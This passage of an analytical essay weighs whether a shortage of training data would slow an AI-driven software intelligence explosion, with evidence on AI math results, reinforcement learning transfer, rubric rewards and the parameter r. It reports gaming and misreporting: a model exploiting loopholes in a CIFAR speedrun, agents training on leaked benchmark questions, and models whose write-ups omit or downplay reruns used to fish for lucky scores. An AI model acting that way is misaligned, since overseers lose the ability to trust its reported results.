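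*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute force, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

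Some of these proofs build closely on human work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee including Douglas and Gross accepted the proof the next month, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. Also in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that solve two standard problems faster than many computer scientists had believed possible. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof of this result, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

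These results refute the ceiling version of the objection as a general claim. A system that began by learning from human text can discover things that no person knew, and in mathematics it can do so faster than the whole profession had been. The results also undermine the premise that nothing can replace human-written data, because a checked proof is new training material that no person had to write.

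They don't show that the systems are better than people at every part of mathematics. People might have found the new theorems themselves with more time. The count also overrepresents famous problems, because AI companies put the most effort into them.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from RLVR. The startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing question about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on how the model was trained. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not published full training methods for the models behind these results, so outsiders can't separate the effects of larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long searches. They also can't run the pass@k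 comparison that might show which of these supplied the new ability.

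## Whether reinforcement learning carries over to work that cannot be checked automatically

A software intelligence explosion needs AI that is good at research as a whole. Automated researchers would have to choose questions, interpret messy results and recognise when to abandon a project. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking in the way that Lean can check a proof, and it may take months to find out whether the researchers chose well. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems also improves this kind of judgement, a shortage of human data may hardly matter. If it doesn't, developers must either find a way to reward judgement directly or collect scarce records of people exercising it.

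Chen and colleagues split the problem of setting research directions into verification, which means telling good results from bad ones, and deciding what to evaluate. A better judge doesn't help with the second part.

### Rewards without an answer key

One way to reward work that has no single right answer is to write a scoring guide, or rubric. An expert breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions with weights, and a model reads each attempt and answers them. The reward is

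Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of item *i* and *cᵢ* is 1 if the attempt satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for asking about other medicines and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that does the first and last earns 6/9, or 0.67.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. On a set of health questions, their best version scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating. The test was also graded with rubrics, so part of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics.

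Work can also score well on a rubric and still not be good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

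A developer can instead have a model judge each answer as a whole. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta had a Llama 2 model score its own answers, then trained it to prefer the better ones. Between the first version and the third, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of chat answers rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its answers also more than doubled in length. The test was judged by another model, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so it is hard to tell how much the answers improved.

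Model judges seem to notice style more readily than substance. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which nine models revised drafts in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to score philosophical arguments and found that they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model trained on such a judge's scores would inherit its weaknesses.

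Forecasting is more promising, because events eventually supply the answer. The model gives a probability *p*, and the developer later penalises it by (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The model can't gain by bluffing or by sounding confident. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used rewards of this kind in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), with questions from a prediction market. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat OpenAI's much stronger o1 model in accuracy, and its probabilities were better calibrated. They did have to penalise gibberish and forecasts without reasons during training.

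The drawback is that a model asked to predict which research programme will have succeeded in two years can't be rewarded until then. A developer can avoid the wait by using questions whose outcomes are already known, but only if those outcomes weren't in the model's training data.

The most natural reward for AI research is the result of an experiment. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked three models to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the record by 7.6%, but it also exploited loopholes in the task's wording, so people had to regrade its entries.

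PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can improve small language models after pretraining. Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs* gives the best agent's score as 23.2%, about three times the untouched models' 7.5% but less than half the 51.1% scored by human teams who had trained the same models at their own labs. Scores had risen quickly from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.9% in September 2025. But a test with an exact score can still be easy to cheat. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them, and others wrote test questions into their training data.

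### What practice on mathematics and code transfers

Developers wouldn't need a separate reward for every skill if training on checkable problems improved everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) by comparing more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. They found that in most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

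These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating written solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. The training method therefore explains at least some of the poor transfer in the wider comparison.

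How well training transfers also depends on the field it transfers to. Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems from six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Training on other fields easily improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science, but it improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when it trained on them directly. The researchers link this to pretraining, in which models see much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three fields.

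Training in one field can bring large gains in a neighbouring one. In the *Absolute Zero* experiments described earlier, a model that practised only on code gained about 15 points in mathematics. But all of these tests had checkable answers, so they don't show whether judgement would improve too. If the pattern Cheng and colleagues found also holds for judgement, research judgement will probably behave more like the poorly covered fields, because few people write down how they make such judgements.

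METR's November 2026 update provides more direct evidence. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The same update found that abilities on coding tasks were still growing exponentially. Nobody tested the same models without reinforcement learning, so the update doesn't isolate its effect, but if the training carried over strongly to judgement, the models should have produced at least a few usable designs. In September, Forethought likewise considered generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited".

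### Training tasks as the scarce input

If a skill doesn't transfer, developers have to build reinforcement learning environments where the model can practice it. Each environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works, and a way to score the outcome. To make one for programming, an engineer might take a real project, undo an old bug fix, and ask the model to repair the program. The reward depends on whether the repair passes the tests written for the original fix. The engineer also has to make sure that the model can't find the old fix in the project's history, that the tests accept solutions different from the original, and that the software starts up the same way every time.

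Most office work has no existing tests, so people who have done the job have to supply both the tasks and the standards. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and Scale AI has moved from casual crowd workers to credentialed experts, as Forethought recounts. The startup Mechanize builds difficult environments out of real software systems. The work is slow enough to need many suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 14 specialised data companies to make just 206 tasks for a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, law and AI research.

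Companies publish few prices for reinforcement learning environments, but The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Machine-written prose is far cheaper, at less than $100,000 per trillion tokens. The difference suggests that the shortage has moved from text to tasks, much as willdepue argued.

For AI research, running the tasks may cost more than writing them. The benchmark OpenRSI lists three sample projects that each take between 5,815 and 20,864 chip-hours per run on NVIDIA H100s. At $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour, one run of the pretraining project, which takes 18,432 chip-hours, costs $46,000 to $55,000. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. Making 16 attempts at the pretraining project would cost $740,000 to $880,000 and yield only 16 scores, whereas R1-Zero learned from more than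 5 million scores.

Developers therefore have a strong incentive to train on small experiments and hope that the skill carries over to large ones. The image-classifier contest is an extreme case, since each run takes one chip and very little time. But an idea that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one, and part of becoming a good researcher is learning to recognise which ideas will still work at larger scale.

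Forethought expects AI to be able to build training environments itself, arguing that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. AI companies also have an advantage when the skill they want to train is AI research, because they can watch a model fail on real projects. They can then have other models write tests, rubrics and exercises for that weakness, with human experts helping for as long as they are useful.

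*Absolute Zero* showed that a model can set its own small programming exercises when a computer runs the code. METR's result is less encouraging for broader work, because designing an evaluation is very close to designing an environment. Both require a task that measures the intended skill and a score that is hard to game. Forethought's plan to cover a weak area with new tasks would be expensive without people or better AI designers. In the worst case Forethought considers, models generalise so poorly that developers must construct data for most parts of the AI research process, by recording researchers' screens or building environments for each activity.

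### A method with a score

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a whole research project, from idea to result. Owen explains that the models had to match a human-developed method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing this method. Each was given 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to beat, but had no internet access.

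On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% when the researchers compared the two after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The models' reports made their methods look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a test score varies by a standard deviation of half a point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs should beat the average by about 0.77 points with no improvement in the method. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company using such models for research would have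 to check every claim, which would take up much of the time it hoped to save.

Two newer models had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the human technique without naming it, so Owen attributes most of its success to memory. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the published result even when the researchers gave it the full paper. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. But a single technique is a small sample, and Owen notes that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

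### Two papers judged by the people who knew the answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

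The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed help with only one software bug. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the original authors'.

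The two agents lacked persistence with good ideas and willingness to drop bad ones. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection.

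Kirgis and colleagues think an AI reviewer that is better at judging research than the agent is at doing it could supply a reward for reinforcement learning, which developers might use to train research judgement. The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer about fifteen times, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewer, whose opinion both agents gave too much weight, recommended accepting early drafts, so training on its verdicts would have rewarded bad work.

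The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, both of which may have made them harsher. The experiments also covered only two questions, which is very few. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or tools probably doesn't explain them. Both models were several months behind the best available by December 2026.

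### A growing chasm or an unusually measurable field

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three worked on the study with Kirgis, so their essay isn't independent support for it, but other evidence also suggests a gap. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that it rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on that measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI's models managed in real work, and 41 times those at Google.

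One reply is that AI research is unusually easy to measure. A biologist may wait years for a clinical trial, whereas a training run produces a loss and test scores, often within hours. If these measurements are enough, AI could improve AI without becoming good at philosophy or graphic design. Some evidence from Anthropic supports this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal data over 11 weeks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

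Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the estimate doesn't show whether judgement is improving at the same rate.

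Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, doubts that automating every well-defined task would remove the need for people. He expects them to keep doing the work between tasks, which is "hard to formalize but still essential". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's estimate that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But that estimate counts choosing next year's training method the same as choosing what to rerun this afternoon.

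Epoch AI's test is also evidence against the measurability argument, because its task returned a score. The agents could see how well each method worked and still failed to find a good one. A score lets a researcher discard bad ideas, but somebody has to produce a good one first. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists four recent improvements made with the help of AI in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It contrasts such optimisations with deeper human contributions such as Muon, a new way of updating a model's parameters that cut training time by 21% in October 2024.

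If experiments take little compute, an AI might make up for weak ideas by trying a great many, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did. That works in a contest with short runs, but not when each run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and the company can do only a few. So the case for treating AI research as measurable is strongest for the many small improvements to existing methods, and weakest for the decision to replace a method altogether. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of each. If small improvements account for most of it, reinforcement learning on experiments could drive rapid progress even though research judgement lags behind.

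## Whether a data limit slows an intelligence explosion or only delays it

The effect of a data shortage depends on when it comes. Before AI can match human researchers, a shortage would postpone an intelligence explosion. During the explosion, it would slow progress or perhaps stop it. Afterwards, it would leave AI superhuman at AI research but untrained in most other work. In its September 2026 analysis, the most detailed on the subject, Forethought considers a significant delay plausible before the explosion and expects a fairly minor slowdown during it. It guesses that afterwards AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

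### Before AI matches human researchers

Forethought says little about the first phase, although it concedes most to the data objection there. The length of the delay would depend on how well reinforcement learning generalises as developers scale it up. Weak results on research judgement so far suggest that developers may have to create training data for most parts of AI research.

Building training environments by hand would be slow. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that Mechanize describes each of its environments as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a frontier model. He doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence by fixing failures one at a time. But a rich company could hire many engineers to work in parallel. If AI research involved 10,000 such weaknesses, 1,000 engineers could fix them in ten weeks.

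Finding the right thousand people is harder. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions. He told Transformer that there are "only so many" top experts in attacking AI systems to hire, and that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

### Why the explosion itself needs little new text

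The objection that there is too little text becomes much weaker once AI can do the research. Training computation is about six times the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens (*C* = 6*ND*), so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train on a hundred times as much text only by making the model a hundred times smaller. A software intelligence explosion therefore has to come from getting more out of each operation and each token. Forethought adds that a very fast explosion would probably require companies to reduce the computing power used in training.

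A sceptic could reply that past software improvements took an exponentially growing number of experiments. Forethought agrees, and says the computing power for those experiments could be a bottleneck, but points out that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. All the entrants in Slowrun, for example, train on 100 million tokens.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion still depend on data indirectly, because they extrapolate the past rate of software improvement, and part of that improvement may have come from better data.

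### The parameter *r*

Many of these forecasts depend on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research done so far would make software four times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. But each doubling also takes more effort than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The time each doubling takes, relative to the previous one, is therefore

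2^(1/*r*) / 2.

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× |
| 1 | 2× | The same |
| 2 | 1.4× | 0.7× |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, because the research then gets harder faster than the researchers multiply. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. The model stops applying before then, when software gets close to whatever limit there is.

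According to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), the usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) estimates that software efficiency grows at about 1.1 a year and research labour at about 0.85. If these are natural-log rates, efficiency grows threefold a year and labour 2.3-fold. With labour as the only input, *r* is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

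### How much of past progress was better data

Estimates of the numerator vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the threefold figure as the standard one, which comes from a 2024 paper on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. It puts many benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks.

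MIRI's own estimate is 16 to 60 times a year, based on models released between 2023 and 2025 and including training after pretraining. It measures how efficiently later developers reach a level that someone has already reached, and some of them may have trained on the output of stronger models. The leading system in an explosion would have no stronger model to learn from, so the highest estimates are probably the least relevant.

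The table shows what each estimate implies if research labour grows at Ho and Whitfill's rate. The last column assumes that half of the yearly doublings came from a source that would run out during an explosion. Both that share and the labour growth rate are illustrative.

| Efficiency gain per year | *r* | *r* without half of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 6× | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 16× | 3.3 | 1.6 |
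| 60× | 4.8 | 2.4 |

On the threefold estimate, losing half of the doublings would turn an explosion into a slowdown. On the sixfold estimate, progress would barely accelerate.

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data. The estimates compare how much computing power different models needed to reach the same score, and they count the whole difference as algorithmic progress. Kang and colleagues reached the same loss with as little as a tenth of the training by mixing in rephrased web pages, which such an estimate would record as up to tenfold algorithmic progress. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured gains came from data. Reed, citing Anson Ho and the researcher Beren Millidge, thinks most of them did.

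AI companies' budgets are at least consistent with that. Transformer reports that they now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects them to have spent tens of billions on custom training environments by the time AI automates AI research, and doubts a software-only explosion largely for that reason.

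Kaplan's December 2026 article seems to point the other way, since it says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with computing power and data supplying the rest. But Kaplan's category is broad. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), his example of an algorithmic advance is large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic hasn't published how much each technique contributed. Reinforcement learning is a better method, but it also needs a great many tasks and verifiers, many of them built by people, so the same gain could be credited to either algorithms or data.

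A direct test would be to train models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data, then see which change accounts for the improvement. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments that isolate the role of data in this way.

Even if data accounts for a large share of AI progress, some of that contribution would continue during an intelligence explosion. Filtering and rephrasing data are also software research, and AI could keep improving them. Only the gains from finding human expertise that developers hadn't yet used would run out.

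### Gains that depend on more computing power

Past progress may also be a poor guide for a reason that has little to do with data. Some inventions pay off mainly in large training runs, and developers couldn't scale up much in a software explosion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) to argue that the Transformer made a huge difference when it replaced LSTMs, an older network design, and that its advantage grows with scale.

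Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had trained the new model with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold. Because *r* depends on growth rates, the correction multiplies it by log 2.5/log 3.3, or about 0.76, which would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9.

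Davidson still thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. In its September analysis, Forethought had considered a much larger correction. It suggested that progress might be half as fast with fixed computing power, which would halve *r* and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

Experiments need computing power as well as people. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, about two thirds of research output depends on it, and allowing for this cuts the effective *r* by a factor of about three, to below 1. With numbers like those, the explosion fizzles however much data there is. (The penalty would be smaller if more efficient software also made the experiments themselves cheaper.)

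Computing power may also explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, 80% of which METR tentatively attributed to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. So part of the speed-up may come from an input that would hardly grow in a software explosion.

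### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought's first reason to expect a data-related slowdown is the human-quality ceiling. A good undergraduate's solution to a problem lies below it, and a future superintelligence's solution would lie above it. Until now, people have improved data by moving it up towards the ceiling, whether by discarding bad text, hiring experts, or building tasks from software that skilled engineers wrote. Each method relied on quality that already existed in what people knew or had made.

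Nobody yet has skills above the human ceiling, so an AI would have to think at length to write a better demonstration than any it had seen. That thinking would take computing power it could have used for experiments. The AI would also have to design tasks that teach it to make better software than any that exists.

In some fields, developers can clearly construct training data that exceeds human ability. A human expert can set a problem that no person could solve, as long as a program can check the solution, and any solution that passes is better than a person could have produced. Forethought expects this approach to keep working. But constructing data takes more work than collecting it, so progress should slow when developers run out of data to collect.

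There is some evidence that the slowdown would be mild. Developers have been approaching the data limit for years, and progress hasn't obviously suffered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But budgets were also growing very fast, which weakens this evidence. Progress may have become harder to achieve, with higher spending making up for it.

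### The paradigm tax

The second reason is the paradigm tax. Forethought expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to have very uneven abilities. They would be fast, numerous and trained on a wide range of text, but they would need far more data than a person does to learn something new. They would make up for this by training on the huge human literature on current methods. Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it, and the original paper alone would not have been enough.

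If an AI invents a better technique, nobody will have written about it yet, so the AI may fall behind people at the new technique even if it matched them at the old ones. Discovering an idea is also different from understanding it well. Forethought notes that physicists now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

Before an AI could write useful textbooks on a new training method, someone would have to run experiments to find out how the method performs on different problems, which settings break it, and which explanations of it are wrong. The writing itself would be cheap, at less than $100,000 per trillion tokens for simple rephrasing. But synthetic text usually needs to be mixed with human writing to work well, and there would be no human writing on the new method.

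Something like this slowdown may already be visible. In Epoch AI's research test, Claude Fable 5 failed to reproduce the results of a recent human-devised method even when given the full paper.

A company whose AI has little training data on new techniques can stick to the ones the AI already knows, but then it gives up promising ideas, which also slows progress. Or it can work on improving synthetic data, making training more data-efficient, or getting models to learn more from what they read in a prompt. People also start with little experience of a new technique and need time to learn it. Forethought expects AI eventually to become much better than people at learning new techniques, because thousands of copies could practise a new method at once.

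A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter raises the possibility that inefficient learning could prevent an intelligence explosion, not only slow it. Research taste has to keep up as the field changes, and a researcher who needs enormous amounts of data can't update that taste quickly. If so, progress on fixed hardware might not accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

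### Constant and growing handicaps

Forethought's main claim is that neither problem changes whether progress accelerates. Above the ceiling, AI has no unused human expertise to draw on, and new paradigms have no existing literature to learn from. This makes every step harder, but by about the same amount. In Forethought's example, an explosion takes four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

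The argument is valid if the handicap is constant. To see how much depends on that condition, suppose, for illustration, that each step takes 0.7 times as long as the last, which means an *r* of about 2 if each step is a doubling of software efficiency. The table's unit of time is the length of the first step without a handicap.

| Step | No handicap | Constant 50% | Growing 20% per step | Growing 50% per step |
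|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| All steps | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.3 | No limit |

If a data limit slows every step by the same factor, the explosion takes longer, but each step still takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If that factor grows from step to step, it lowers *r*. With growth of 20% per step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as long as the last, which is what an *r* of about 1.3 would give. With growth of 50%, each step takes 1.05 times as long as the last, so progress no longer accelerates. Acceleration stops when the factor grows by about 43% per step, since 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

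Which case is more likely depends on how well the AI can check its work. A proof checker is as reliable on a superhuman proof as on a student's exercise, so in mathematics there is no obvious reason for the handicap to grow. Without a reliable check, it seems more likely to grow. In *R-Zero*, the model's own answer key became less accurate as the questions got harder. AI research lies between the two. Experiments return scores, but the value of a bolder idea may show up only in larger, longer ones.

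The paradigm tax probably grows at first, because early automated researchers would mostly use techniques that people have written about, and later ones would use fewer of them. But once none of the important techniques has a human literature, the tax stops growing. If the handicap started at 10%, rose by ten percentage points a step to 50% and then stayed there, the total in the example would be 4.3. If a 50% handicap lasted for three steps and then vanished, because the AI had learned to learn as efficiently as people, the total would be 4.4. Both totals are shorter than in the constant case.

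Forethought also describes a model in which reaching the ceiling favors an intelligence explosion. In this model, data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, but no harder after passing it. Recent progress would already include a small extra slowdown each year, and those slowdowns would end at the ceiling, so *r* would rise. Forethought finds this less natural than a single jump in difficulty, because collecting data and constructing it are very different activities.

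Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a calculated result. In the example, the explosion stays within that limit as long as the handicap grows by no more than about 21% per step. But the example starts with a high *r* of 2. If *r* were 1.1, each doubling would take 0.94 times as long as the last without the handicap, and a handicap growing by only 7% per step would end the acceleration.

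The evidence therefore favours a constant or temporary handicap in the parts of research where experiments can score the results, but it doesn't settle what would happen in the other parts. No one has measured how a handicap changes over successive generations of fully automated researchers, because no such researchers exist yet.

### Data for the rest of the economy

An AI that was superhuman at AI research would still not know how to run a warehouse or settle an insurance claim. Forethought expects it to learn such jobs at least as efficiently as people do, and lists several possible methods, including better training from scratch, synthetic data built from a little real data, and models that learn on the job by accumulating internal "thoughts" instead of words.

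On that assumption, the amount of data needed is modest. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would supply about 333 years of experience per job, or about eight full careers. A model that learned as slowly as today's would need far more. If the workers also narrated everything they did, at the rate assumed earlier for researchers thinking aloud, their narration would come to about 6.5 billion tokens per job, while Llama 3 trained on more than 2,000 times as many.

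Combining recordings from different people also has a limit, because recording a thousand people for four months can't capture the whole of a five-month project. Plenty of skilled work, such as running a company or planning a building, consists of decisions whose results take years to appear. For roles that only one person holds, Forethought accepts that AI would have to follow that person around, like an apprentice.

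Companies may also refuse to hand over their data. Many rely on private records and methods to keep competitors out, and those competitors could use an AI trained on the records. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

If a firm's data would create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn from it alone, an AI company could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares. Forethought gives an example of how this could still fail. Three companies sell bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the one that held out would take $4 of that because the others couldn't do without it. The two sellers would then share $1, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell first. If all three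 sold, at least one would get $3 or less, when it could have earned $4 by holding out.

The other answer is an exclusive deal, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use the model. The firm keeps its advantage, though the AI learns more slowly than it would from pooled data. Forethought finds this answer more convincing. Firms might still distrust the AI company, employees might resist training their replacements, and privacy law could cause delays in heavily regulated industries. Competition would weaken all of these obstacles, because a firm that held out would struggle against a rival that had already automated. Forethought bases its guess of one year on this competitive pressure, so the guess applies much less to governments, hospitals or monopolies.

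### Data that doesn't exist yet

Reed replies that recording and buying data can't be enough, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. Greater data efficiency doesn't help when there is no data to learn from. Most writing about jobs describes them or gives advice, without recording the steps. Training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Reed asks how good AI would be at programming today if the internet had never existed, and suggests that AI is in that position for most tasks.

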